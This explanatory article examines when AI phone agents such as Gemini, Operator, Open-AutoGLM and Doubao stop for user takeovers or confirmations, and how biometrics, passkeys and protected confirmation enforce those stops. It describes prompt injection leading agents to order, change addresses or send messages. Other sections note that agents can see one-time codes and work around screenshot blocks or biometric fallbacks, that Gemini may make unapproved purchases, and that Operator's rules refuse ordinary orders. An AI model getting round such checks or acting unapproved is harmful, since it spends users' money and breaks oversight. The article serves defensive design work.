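# Handing control back to the user for logins, payments and confirmations on phone agents

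## What it means for a phone agent to hand back control

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a phone's apps by reading the screen and issuing taps, swipes and text. The user makes a request in ordinary language, such as "reorder my last coffee", and the agent opens the app and works through its menus much as a person would. The app needs no special connection to the agent. This also means the agent can press any button on the screen, including those that spend money, message a stranger or change account details.

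A handoff is a point where developers have a phone agent stop and pass a decision, or the screen itself, to the user. The agent usually carries on with the task afterwards. Most handoffs come at logins, payments and messages, where a mistake can lose the user money or expose private information.

### The loop and the place for a pause

*Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026), a tutorial for developers, shows a phone agent in its simplest form. A program takes a screenshot of an Android phone and sends it, with the user's request, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images. The model returns an instruction such as `click(y=300, x=500)`. The coordinates run from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, so the program has to convert them to pixels. On a screen 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high, this click lands 540 pixels across and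 576 down. The program then makes the phone respond as though a finger had tapped that spot, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model proposes no further action or the program reaches its limit of 100 turns.

The tutorial's program injects taps through the Android Debug Bridge, which lets developers control a phone from a computer. An agent built into the phone can use a system permission instead. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, the Nubia M153, a phone that went on sale to Chinese developers in December 2025, grants ByteDance's Doubao assistant the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which phones normally reserve for their own system components.

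The model itself never touches the phone. It proposes an action and ordinary code executes it, so the program can pause before anything happens. Gemini 3.5 Flash can attach a marker named `safety_decision` to an action that it judges to need the user's approval. A properly built program looks for the marker and, if it finds one, asks the user before injecting the tap. The tutorial's demonstration code executes the action first, then looks for the marker and reports to the model that the user has approved. The tutorial tells developers to replace this code before real use, but the example shows that this kind of pause can fail in two ways, because the model may not attach the marker or the code may ignore it.

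Other designs include the pause among the actions the model can choose. *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, the documentation for a phone agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists ten actions. Nine are ordinary operations such as launching an app, tapping, typing, swiping and waiting. The tenth, `Take_over`, asks a person to handle a login or a captcha (a puzzle that sites use to block automated programs). The model therefore decides to stop in the same way that it decides to tap, using the same screenshot. If it fails to recognise a login page, it will choose another action and continue without handing back control.

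The user can also take control without being asked. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents on professional desktop software, separates takeovers that a human starts from help that the agent requests. In a human-started takeover, an expert watches the agent in real time and steps in at a serious error or before an irreversible action. Someone who has delegated a coffee order to do something else isn't watching that closely, so the handoffs that matter to them are the ones the agent starts. After either kind, the agent in *ProSoftArena* continues from whatever state the human left behind, which a phone agent would do by taking its next screenshot.

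An interruption can also come in the middle of an action. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a designer must then decide whether the agent stops immediately or finishes the current step, and how the user can undo what the agent has already done.

### Takeovers, confirmations and clarifying questions

In a takeover, the agent waits while the user operates the app directly. The user performs the final action, such as typing the password or pressing the payment button.

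In a confirmation, the agent prepares an action, the user approves or refuses it, and the agent performs it if the user approves. For example, the agent writes a message and presses "send" once the user agrees.

An agent asks a clarifying question to get missing information or a preference from the user. The agent still performs whatever action follows, but the user has only answered the question and has not approved any particular step.

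How an agent hands back control determines what the model sees as well as who presses the button. The model sees the user's answer to a clarifying question, but it need not see a password typed during a takeover. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), the announcement of its web browser agent, OpenAI promised that Operator would neither collect nor screenshot what the user entered while in control. On the help page for the phone agent in its Gemini assistant, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google tells users to keep passwords and card details out of the chat and enter them in the app after taking control.

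Jia, He and colleagues (2025), in *ReInAgent*, built a phone agent largely around the clarifying question. Their opening example is a Starbucks order in which the user asks for an Americano but forgets to give the delivery address, or the drink costs more than the user's budget. The agent keeps a list of slots to fill, such as the product, the address and the cup size. It asks the user when the current page requires a slot that is still empty, or when a filled slot conflicts with what the screen shows. It is also instructed to ask about choices the app has already made, such as a preselected small cup when the user never mentioned size. On complex tasks with gaps of this sort, Jia and colleagues report a success rate 25% higher than that of Mobile-Agent-v2, an earlier phone agent. But they designed the tasks to contain such gaps, which favours an agent that asks, so the figure does not measure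 the gain on everyday errands.

ReInAgent also uses takeovers. When the component that operates the screen runs into trouble, it describes the problem and another component classifies it. If the description mentions a login, a verification, a payment or repeated failure, the agent asks the user to operate the screen. If changing a slot would solve the problem, the agent asks the user a question instead. The agent's instructions are inconsistent about phone numbers. One counts a phone number as private information that the user should handle on the screen, while another has the agent ask for it in conversation.

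Payment on a phone agent is a takeover if the user makes the tap that completes it, and a confirmation if the agent completes it after the user approves. Google lists finalising a transaction among the steps for which Gemini may ask the user to take control. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, reports from a hands-on test that Gemini stops at the checkout page and leaves the payment to the user. On that evidence, Gemini's payment step is a takeover, although some coverage suggests that the user approves and the agent then pays. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* has the user "confirm" any purchase, and Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* has Gemini ask for a final confirmation before it completes the action.

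### One coffee, five stops

Suppose a user wants one cup of the same coffee they ordered last week, delivered. The app has logged them out, the delivery address has to change because they are at the office today, and the driver needs a message about which entrance to use. Then someone has to pay for the order.

This is an ordinary request. Google gives "Reorder my last coffee" as an example, and Singh had Gemini repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier, which worked satisfactorily after some back-and-forth. Based on Google's published rules, the steps should be as follows.

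| Step | Handoff | Who performs the final action |
|---|---|---|
| Open the app and find the last order | None | The agent |
| Log in | Takeover | The user, who types the password |
| Find out which address to use | Clarifying question | The agent, which enters the answer |
| Change the delivery address | Confirmation | The agent, once the user approves |
| Message the driver | Confirmation | The agent, once the user approves |
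| Pay | Takeover | The user, who presses the button |

That makes five stops. If the user gives the office address in the original request and is still logged in, the agent can skip the question and the first takeover, which leaves three. The number also depends on the product. Under OpenAI's rules, Operator would have asked the user to take over for the card details, then asked for approval of the order and submitted it itself. The payment may also be a protected step, which the phone, the app or a payment service will not complete without proof that the user is present, such as a fingerprint or a PIN. The agent then has to stop whether or not its designers planned for it.

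### From browsers to phones

Agents that work in a web browser made this pattern familiar. Operator, which OpenAI released to its $200-a-month subscribers on 23 January 2025, followed other agents that worked from screenshots. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noted that its interface closely resembled a demonstration Anthropic had published the previous October, and Z.ai's project page, *AutoGLM* (2024), dates that agent's first release to the same month. But Operator had unusually explicit rules for stopping. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and captchas, and to seek approval before submitting an order or sending an email. It also gave control back when it got stuck. On email and financial sites, it required close supervision and could pause if the user left.

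OpenAI added the confirmations because of the error rate it measured in testing. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of the model, without safeguards, on 100 requests of the kind the company expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food delivery. OpenAI credits confirmations with cutting the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed one, and OpenAI later reported 94% for a successor. The 92% and 94% figures measure only how often the model asked. The user still has to check the order and notice the wrong item for a confirmation to prevent the mistake.

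Researchers were building similar controls around the same time. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes CowPilot, which lets users pause or override an agent during web navigation, and Morae, which pauses automatically when it detects a decision the user should make. *MAESTRO* also criticizes all such designs because they keep automation as the default and give the user a say only at breakpoints.

Phone agents adopted this pattern from late 2025. Doubao's agent arrived on the Nubia M153 on 1 December, and a week later Z.ai published Open-AutoGLM, a free version of its phone agent that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions and to take over for logins and captchas. In February 2026, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced Google's version for Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, at first for food delivery, groceries and rides in the United States and Korea. Gemini works in the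 apps on the user's own phone, whereas Operator had worked in a remote browser. It uses a virtual display (a screen that exists only in the phone's memory), so the user can do something else meanwhile. Google expanded the feature that May under the name Gemini Intelligence and kept the same division of labour. According to Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, the user only has to give the final confirmation. Singh reports that by November the feature had reached Pixel 10 owners in India, Japan and the UK.

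### Three questions for the evidence

A phone agent can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to hand back control. In a missed handoff, it continues when it should have stopped, such as by placing a coffee order without asking. In a needless handoff, it stops at a step it could and should have done itself. Google warns users that Gemini might make either error, by completing a purchase without permission or by asking the user to take over a step it can normally do. Counting only one kind of error reveals little, because an agent that stopped before every tap would never miss a handoff but would be useless.

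Even when the agent hands back control correctly, the handoff can fail if the user rubber-stamps the request, approving it without checking what it does. Google tells users to review confirmation requests closely and holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. A takeover doesn't prevent this problem, because the user can press the payment button without reading the address line.

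The interruptions may outweigh the effort an agent saves. Sherwood News predicted of the early Operator that users would "probably have to spend more time babysitting the agent" than doing the task themselves. Engadget raised a related doubt about phones, where years of design work have already made most apps quick to use by hand. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design study of agents that run while the user is busy elsewhere, notes that a clarification and a request for a decision place different demands on attention. A question about cup size takes a word to answer, while a takeover means picking up the phone, working out where the agent has got to and operating the app. On a single coffee order, five stops could easily take more effort than the agent saves. Google's showcase, in which the agent reads a class syllabus and fills a shopping cart with the course books, also stops at the checkout, but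 by then the agent has done far more of the work.

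## Choosing which steps go back to the user

A developer who wants to cut some of the five stops on the coffee errand needs a reason for keeping or removing each one. Product rules and research papers give roughly five reasons for handing a step back to the user: it uses a secret, it spends money, the user can't undo it, it sends or posts something in the user's name, or it commits the user to something later. Several of these often apply to the same step, but they don't all require the same kind of handoff.

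### Five reasons, tried on one coffee

The password is the only reason for the agent to stop at the coffee app's login, since logging in is free and affects nobody else, and the user can reverse it by logging out. Phone agents often send their screenshots and text to a model on a company's servers, so a password that passes through the agent may also leave the phone. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the agent would still have the password when it typed it. The user should therefore take over to enter any secret. The user doesn't need to take over if the app has remembered the login, or if it has saved the card and the agent can pay without seeing the full number.

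When an agent is about to spend money, the user mainly needs a chance to refuse the amount. A confirmation gives them that, so spending alone is not a strong reason for a takeover. It is harder to decide where the spending happens. In a coffee order, adding the drink to the cart costs nothing, but choices made before payment, such as a larger cup, a tip or faster delivery, set the price. A single confirmation at the end can cover all of these if the final screen lists them.

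Whether the user can undo a step depends on the app and on how much time has passed. AppleInsider's *Apple researchers work to stop AI from taking actions you didn't approve* gives the example of a deleted message that the user can recover for only two minutes. A coffee order may work the same way, with free cancellation until the café starts making it, but the agent can't tell from the "order" button how long that will be.

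*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple and the University of Washington, presents a taxonomy of what an action on a screen can affect. The researchers developed it through workshops with experts in AI safety and interface design. Its categories include the impact on the user, the impact on other people, reversibility and "rollback effect". It makes sense to separate the last two because a user might manage to cancel a coffee order and still lose the delivery fee. The researchers then collected demonstrations of actions with real consequences, had crowdworkers label them, and evaluated how well language models could assign the categories. The study is about classifying actions and doesn't establish when Apple's Siri hands back control.

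Sending the message to the driver requires no secret and costs nothing, but the driver will assume it came from the user and will blame the user if it is rude or wrong. An agent can send a correction but can't make the driver forget the first message. Asking the user to confirm the message works well here because the user can judge a short text by reading it.

The plain coffee errand doesn't commit the user to anything later. But suppose the checkout page offers a free month of delivery membership, and the agent accepts it to avoid today's delivery fee. The user spends less today and can still cancel, but will be charged monthly after the free month unless they remember to do so. An agent that stopped only for spending would miss this commitment. The same reason for handing back control applies to creating an account, which usually means accepting terms, and to booking an appointment, which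 may cost nothing unless the user misses it.

### Where the reasons disagree

The address change differs from the other four stops. It uses no secret, spends no money and creates no obligation. The user can change it back, and nobody receives a message. Yet Google lists it among the steps that need confirmation, probably because the later payment buys delivery to that address. If the address is wrong when the user pays, the coffee will go to the wrong place.

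A developer could deal with this by having the agent ask the user when it changes the address, or by showing the address at the payment stop. Showing it at the payment stop removes one interruption and is probably good enough for a single coffee, as long as the user reads the address line. It works less well if the app saves the new address as the default, because the mistake can then reappear on next week's order.

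Confirming the change also helps guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the content of an app. Google warns that such an instruction could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages through an app. These are almost exactly the steps that Google returns to the user. A request to confirm an address the user never mentioned gives them a chance to notice that someone else's text has steered the agent.

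The severity of a step doesn't determine whether the user should take over or only confirm it. Logging in has little outward effect, but the user still needs to take over to enter the password. Sending a message can damage a friendship or cost someone a job, yet a confirmation is usually enough. If a developer reserved takeovers for the most serious steps, the agent would end up typing passwords.

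*PhoneHarness* (2026), which presents a phone agent and a benchmark comparing it with others, uses a roughly similar ranking. The benchmark sorts its safety tasks into those an agent may carry out directly, those it must confirm first and those it must never automate. For the last group, either refusing or deferring to the user counts as correct. On the coffee errand, however, refusing at the login page ends the order, whereas a user takeover lets it continue.

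Some steps go back to the user because of the user's preferences rather than the step's consequences. If three drinks match the request at the same price, putting one in the cart is free, private and reversible, but the user may still want to choose. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to detect this situation.

A list of reasons for returning control also has to be matched to every screen where one applies, and apps have many screens. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, a short workshop paper from Huawei, try to find these screens automatically. They note that developers usually train agents to finish tasks regardless of safety, and that many of the agents' actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and completing transactions, are irreversible. Their method starts from one demonstrated task. A language model generates more requests for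 the same app, an existing agent attempts them on an emulated Android phone, and training rewards the model for new requests that lead to sensitive screens.

The model stopped producing new requests after 160 attempts in the first round of training, 100 in the second and 70 in the third. Nayak and colleagues take this as evidence that the space of sensitive requests shrinks as the search proceeds, but it may mean that the model had reached the limit of what it could generate. The model itself also labels the screens as critical or not critical, so any kind of screen it doesn't recognise as sensitive would stay off the list. The method could help a developer extend a written rule, but it can't show that the rule is complete.

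### Gemini and Operator

Google divides the steps between two lists. Gemini may ask the user to take control to enter passwords or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalise a transaction. It is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes details such as a delivery address. The takeover list covers more than secrecy requires, since finalising an order with a saved card reveals nothing to the agent. Google hasn't given explicit reasons for either list, but it holds users responsible for unexpected purchases, so it has an obvious interest in having them press the payment button themselves.

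Google's wording is cautious ("may pause", "aims to ask"), and its documents are inconsistent about purchases. Google writes in *Android's Agentic Future*, a post about security and privacy, that it designed Gemini to require confirmation before making purchases on the user's behalf. Read literally, the user approves and Gemini buys. But according to the help page, the user completes the final step, and the items may stay in the cart if the user never does. A reader of the post could reasonably expect Gemini to order a coffee once they tap "yes", when they still have to complete the purchase themselves.

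Before opening the app, Gemini may also show the user a plan of the task and ask them to confirm it. On the coffee errand, a wrong address would be easiest to fix at this point, since the agent hasn't done anything yet. The later stops are still needed, because the plan won't include the membership offer that appears at checkout.

OpenAI took a different approach with Operator, its browser agent. Operator's instructions tell it to ask for final confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. It should not ask at intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. It should leave captchas to the user, and it should not ask for credentials or payment methods unless absolutely necessary. Willison (2025) attributes these instructions to Operator, and Peng and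 colleagues reproduce the same text in an appendix as the safety prompt for an agent in their own field study.

This is a general principle with examples, whereas Google has two lists. The principle handles unfamiliar cases better. For example, accepting a free membership is clearly an external side effect, but it isn't on either of Google's lists. The drawback is that the model has to decide during the task what counts as a final step. Changing the delivery address while buying a coffee could reasonably be treated as an edit to data, which requires asking the user, or as an intermediate step, which doesn't.

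Under the Operator instructions, the model should also decline tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, weapons or gambling, among other things. Taken literally, this means the agent would refuse to order an Irish coffee at all, rather than hand control back to the user at the payment page. The model must also confirm with the user before following any instructions in an email or on a website. This rule is a defence against prompt injection and has no counterpart in Google's two lists.

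For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI now publishes a sample with a much narrower rule. The agent fills in a visitor badge form in a browser, and the confirmation code permits only the controls on that form and only the name Mira. If the model service raises a safety check, the sample stops unless the developer has added a way for a person to approve. Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing dangerous steps, because a forgotten item causes a needless stop rather than an unwanted purchase. But a list of permitted steps would be hard to write for an agent that has to order from any café in any app.

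### Open-AutoGLM

Open-AutoGLM, the free phone agent from Z.ai, handles takeovers and confirmations separately in its code. Its action list gives logins and captchas as reasons for a takeover. For confirmations, the project's documentation, *Open-AutoGLM*, refers only to "sensitive" operations. In the sample code, the confirmation function shows a description of the operation, waits for the user to type "y" or "n", and returns true or false. The takeover function prints a request to complete the step manually and waits for the user to press Enter, but it returns nothing, so the agent has to work out from the next screenshot whether the user logged in.

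A developer can replace both functions and edit the prompt containing the model's instructions. The documentation suggests editing the prompt to improve the model in particular fields or to disable certain apps. This is convenient for research, but it lets whoever runs the program decide which steps go back to the user, so two people with the same phone and model may have agents that stop at different steps.

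Payment can trigger a takeover even though it isn't on the takeover list. When an app shows a payment, password or banking page, the agent's screenshot often comes back black. Open-AutoGLM treats a black screenshot as a sign of a sensitive page and asks the user to take over. In effect, the app's developer has chosen the step, and the model doesn't have to recognise anything. This only covers pages that the app hides from screenshots. If a coffee app leaves its checkout page visible, the agent would at most ask the user to confirm, and only if the operation counted as sensitive.

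*Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* (2026), a walkthrough of the source code, shows that the program treats the task as finished if it can't parse the line in which the model names its next action. A garbled request for help would therefore end the coffee order at the login page. That is better than carrying on, but the user may get a puzzling message instead of a request to log in.

### What the phone makers' models do

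Samsung's Galaxy S26 runs Google's version of screen automation, so Google's two lists apply there too. Several Chinese phone and model makers have published technical reports on models that operate phones. These reports specify which actions a model can choose, but a finished product may have additional rules.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the phone maker vivo that has fourteen actions. One group of actions pauses the task, ends it or returns control to the user, and the model can present a set of choices when it requests an answer or a confirmation. The designers deliberately listed these actions with taps and swipes so that the model compares stopping with every other option at each step. *Open-AutoGLM* works similarly.

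*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent from Alibaba's Qwen project that has a single action for all contact with the user. The agent uses it to request missing information and to get explicit confirmation before it handles sensitive data, payments or other consequential operations. Confirmation seems fine for sharing a delivery address, but approving the use of a password doesn't keep the password secret from the agent.

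Xiaomi's research model can't pause a task for the user to log in. According to *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), the model can ask for missing information, clarification or confirmation when it can't proceed reliably. But when a login, verification or payment authentication blocks the task, it stops with a typed failure, which records the kind of obstacle. This keeps the password safe, but if a coffee app is logged out, the user has to log in and start the errand again unless the surrounding software catches the failure and turns it into a takeover.

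### The Doubao dispute

The rules so far concern the agent and its user. ByteDance's Doubao assistant showed that the apps have a say as well.

The Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in, went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495). According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), an official video showed the assistant comparing prices across shopping apps and booking restaurants. It could operate apps that ByteDance doesn't own, including Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo.

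Problems began within two days. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that on 3 December users complained that WeChat had forcibly logged them out when Doubao tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that users had triggered existing security controls. A later version of the same Yicai Global article says only that the apps are "said to block" the assistant, which is easier to reconcile with WeChat's explanation.

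ByteDance replied on Weibo. It argued that the assistant's permission to tap the screen was a genuine system permission, that no hacking was involved, and that users had to authorise its use. It also promised that Doubao would not handle sensitive authorisations, such as payments or identity verification, for users. In the coffee errand, the user would log in and pay.

The promise didn't end the restrictions. Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025) names the payment service Alipay as one of the earliest platforms to impose limits, and also lists Taobao, Pinduoduo and the food-ordering service Ele.me. Users reported locked or suspended accounts after Doubao attempted payments, purchases or logins. It's unclear how this fits with the promise, because the reports don't show whether the assistant went further than ByteDance intended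 or the apps reacted to automated taps on the way to a payment page where the user would have taken over.

ByteDance then backed down and removed Doubao's ability to control WeChat. In a statement that China Daily (2025) dates to 5 December and Tech Edition to 6 December, it suspended the assistant's use of financial apps, including banking and payment tools. It also stopped Doubao from playing competitive games and collecting rewards that apps offer to human visitors. Some services still worked, including Meituan's food delivery, so a user could presumably have Doubao fill a cart with coffee there and then pay by hand. In financial apps, the assistant was originally supposed to stop at the payment step, but now it couldn't open them even for harmless tasks such as looking up last week's spending.

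One of the app makers' objections was security, since fraudsters also automate taps. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a security specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), attributes the warnings to the way Doubao simulates a person's touches. On this account, a handoff at payment comes too late because the suspicious taps have already happened. One early buyer told Tech Edition that he could log in to his apps manually, but they limited or flagged his accounts once the assistant tried to control them.

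In Singapore Management University's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham says he was surprised that ZTE granted such deep access without the app developers' consent. He expects agents to reduce the time people spend in apps, and with it advertising revenue, and he asks who is accountable for an error when the user hasn't explicitly approved the action. Handing control back to the user before each consequential step would largely answer that question. It wouldn't address the lost advertising revenue, for which he suggests paid interfaces for agents and revenue sharing.

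Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Lv and colleagues that phone makers, model developers and app companies were competing for access to private data, which internet companies regard as their lifeline. According to an AI-generated digest published with the Caixin Global article, Tencent, WeChat's owner, reported Huawei to regulators in 2017 over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations. The phone wasn't making payments, so a payment rule wouldn't have resolved that complaint either.

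According to the same digest, ByteDance defended Doubao as a tool under the user's control that acts only on explicit commands. China Daily reports that the company called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI even as it announced the restrictions, and that it warned against blanket bans. Reports differ on its privacy assurances. Lv and colleagues write that ByteDance promised not to store screen content in the cloud for training, while Tech Edition reports that it claimed the phone doesn't upload screen content at all. The difference matters for anything secret on the screen, because a company can receive a screenshot without keeping it.

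I think both sides were partly right. ByteDance's rule addressed users' worry about unwanted payments, but the app companies were mostly worried about something else.

### A Chinese guideline on verification

On the day the phone went on sale, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, released guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. Lv and colleagues report that the guidelines forbid agents from simulating user behaviour to bypass third-party apps' verification measures. They add that dual authorisation, presumably consent from both the user and the app, would take time to set up.

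In practice, this points to the user taking over for logins, captchas and identity checks, unless the app has agreed to another arrangement. It is narrower than any of the product rules, since nothing in the summary covers messages, address changes or an order that needs no further verification. It also comes from a standards committee and is not a law with penalties. Media reports claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over security and competition, but an unnamed source cited by TechNode said the reports were untrue. In March 2026, well after the phone's launch, *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) still described an urgent Chinese debate over agents, privacy and security.

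### The rules side by side

The table compares the four products that have explicit rules. "Not listed" means the published rule doesn't mention the step, so the agent may or may not stop there. The Operator entries combine its instructions with OpenAI's launch announcement, which left logins and card details to the user.

| Step | Gemini | Open-AutoGLM | Doubao, December 2025 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
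| Log in | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover for identity checks | Takeover |
| Solve a captcha | Not listed | Takeover | Not listed | Takeover |
| Create an account | Takeover | Not listed | Not listed | Confirmation |
| Add the coffee to the cart | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| Change the delivery address | Confirmation | Confirmation if "sensitive" | Not listed | Confirmation, unless it counts as an intermediate step |
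| Message the driver | Confirmation | Confirmation if "sensitive" | Not listed; later no control of WeChat | Confirmation |
| Enter card details | Takeover | Takeover if the screenshot is black | Takeover; later no use of financial apps | Takeover |
| Place the order and pay | Takeover on the help page, confirmation in the blog post | Takeover if the screenshot is black, otherwise confirmation if "sensitive" | Takeover; later no use of financial apps | Confirmation |

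## Steps that only the user can complete

Almost every stop in those product rules depends on the agent recognising that it should stop. If Gemini doesn't recognise a checkout page, Google's lists won't keep it from tapping "place order". The framework in Google's *Android Computer Control*, which lets a preinstalled assistant operate other apps on an Android phone, also leaves most stops to the assistant. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, but the framework doesn't force it to. The only stop the framework forces is when Android asks the user's permission before the assistant operates an app for the first time.

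A step is protected if the agent can't complete it without the user, whatever the agent decides. The test is what happens if the agent taps the button anyway. If the phone then requires a fingerprint, the step is protected, because the agent can't continue until the user provides one. If a coffee app places the order as soon as the agent taps, the step is unprotected, because only the agent's own judgement could have prevented the order.

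### Fingerprint and face checks

Suppose the user's bank requires a fingerprint before it releases the money for the coffee. The bank's app relies on Android to read the sensor. As Google's *Show a biometric authentication dialog* explains, the app calls a system function and specifies which proofs it will accept: a strong biometric, a weaker one, or the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the phone. Android then shows its own dialog, which looks the same in every app.

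The phone compares fingerprints in a trusted execution environment, a part of the phone that runs separately from Android. When a print matches, the software there issues a signed token, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Authentication*. The phone generates a new signing key each time it starts, and the key never leaves the secure environment. Android passes the token to KeyMint, the component that guards apps' cryptographic keys. KeyMint checks the token's signature and time to determine whether the bank's app may use its own key. If so, the app can sign the payment, and the bank can verify that signature.

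A phone agent can tap "pay" and bring up the fingerprint dialog, but it can't produce the authentication token, because the fingerprint has to come from the sensor. Even the INJECT_EVENTS permission that Doubao had on the Nubia M153 only lets an agent create touches on the screen.

An iPhone works similarly. The app chooses a policy and supplies a message explaining why it is requesting the check, and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, performs the check. Apple's *Local Authentication* states that the app receives only a yes or no, never the fingerprint or face data. Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* describes how an app can also store a password or key that the Secure Enclave releases only after a biometric match or entry of the device passcode.

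Face recognition adds a problem, because the user may be looking at the phone for another reason when the agent reaches the checkout. For Apple Pay inside an app, Apple therefore requires a double-click of the side button before Face ID. If the payment takes longer than 60 seconds, the user has to double-click again. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from the button to the Secure Enclave. Apple designed this link so that even software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can't fake a press. On Android, the user by default presses a button after the phone accepts their face. Google recommends keeping this step for purchases but lets developers turn it off for less risky actions.

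Developers can weaken these checks in other ways. Google's sample dialog includes a "Use account password" button, which an agent might tap to reach a page where a password is enough. Developers can also let a key stay usable for some time after the last successful check. If a bank's app protected payments with a five-minute key, a user could touch the sensor to look at their balance, and an agent could make a payment three minutes later without another check. For large payments, Google suggests keys that require a new check every time.

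### Passkey logins

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. When the user sets one up for the coffee app, their password manager stores the private key and the café's server stores the matching public key.

At the next login, the server sends a random challenge. The phone shows a system dialog with the account name, and the user approves with a fingerprint, a face or the screen lock. The phone then signs the challenge with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Every login uses a new challenge, so an old signature cannot be used to log in again.

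With a passkey, the agent can open the login page and tap "sign in", but the user has to complete the sign-in. Passkeys suit phone agents better than passwords because there is no secret on the screen for a screenshot to capture. The takeover is also shorter, since the user touches a sensor instead of typing. However, the service must require a fingerprint or screen lock, because the passkey standard also allows a simpler check that someone is present, such as a tap.

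A passkey protects only the login. Once the user has signed in, the agent can use everything in the coffee app that doesn't require another check, including a saved card.

### Secrets the agent might see

Many apps use a weaker barrier, in which the user types a secret, such as a payment PIN, into an ordinary page. The app can't distinguish injected taps from those of a finger, so the PIN keeps the agent out only if the agent doesn't have it. An agent could get the PIN from the chat, from a note on the phone or from screenshots taken while the user types.

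A phone agent is unlikely to guess the user's PIN. EU payment rules allow at most five failed attempts in a row before the service blocks further tries, and five guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding.

One-time codes have a more serious weakness on phones. A bank or shop sends a short code by SMS or email, and the user types it in to prove that they have the phone or can open the mailbox. But the agent works on the same phone, so it can copy the code if it can open the messages app or if the code appears in a notification in a screenshot.

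Android has made two-factor authentication codes harder for other apps to collect, mainly because malware steals them. Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps* reports that Android 15 stopped untrusted apps from reading these codes in notifications, even if the user had given them access to all notifications.

Android 17, the 2026 version, further restricts apps' access to codes sent by SMS. Android already withheld messages in the SMS Retriever format from most apps for three hours. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, Android 17 extends the delay to WebOTP messages, which name the website that the code is for. An app with permission to read SMS messages now has to wait three hours to read these unless it belongs to that website. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* reports that the delay also covers messages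 in the standard SMS code format. Codes usually expire within minutes, so a three-hour delay makes them useless to the waiting app.

The SMS delay has exceptions, including the default SMS app and companion apps for connected devices. It works by withholding the system's announcement of a new message and filtering searches of the message database, but a phone agent that reads the screen uses neither. An agent that opens the messages app and takes a screenshot can presumably see the code as soon as the user can. The delay does not cover codes sent by email.

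Apps can also hide a page from screenshots, which produces the black images that prompt Open-AutoGLM to ask for a takeover. Developers do this on Android by setting a flag called FLAG_SECURE on the window. Setting the flag doesn't check that the user is present, so an agent that guessed where the "pay" button was could still tap it. Some agents also read the screen through Android's accessibility service, which describes the buttons and text to software for disabled users. The flag doesn't necessarily hide that description.

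Android's optional Advanced Protection mode removes the accessibility permission from apps that aren't labelled as accessibility tools, according to Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections*. An agent that relies on the permission then can't operate the phone at all.

### Android Protected Confirmation

A fingerprint shows that the user was present, but not what they thought they were approving. If the agent enters the wrong address for a coffee order, the user's fingerprint will still authorize it. Google built Android Protected Confirmation to produce evidence that the user saw a particular sentence and agreed to it.

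Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* describes how an app can show a server that the user approved a payment. The app first creates a signing key that works only after the user has confirmed a prompt, and registers it with the server that will receive the approvals. For each payment, the server sends a random value, and the app gives the phone a short text to display, such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?" If the user accepts, the app uses the key to sign the text together with the random value. The server then checks the signature, makes sure that the random value is new, and compares the text with the payment, because the text is all the user has confirmed.

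The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* says that secure hardware controls the prompt, so the guarantee should hold even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel. The project's *Protected confirmation implementation* tells phone makers to accept only input that the user generates while the prompt is open, so an injected tap shouldn't count. For the coffee order, the text could include the price and the delivery address, and the café could refuse any order that didn't match.

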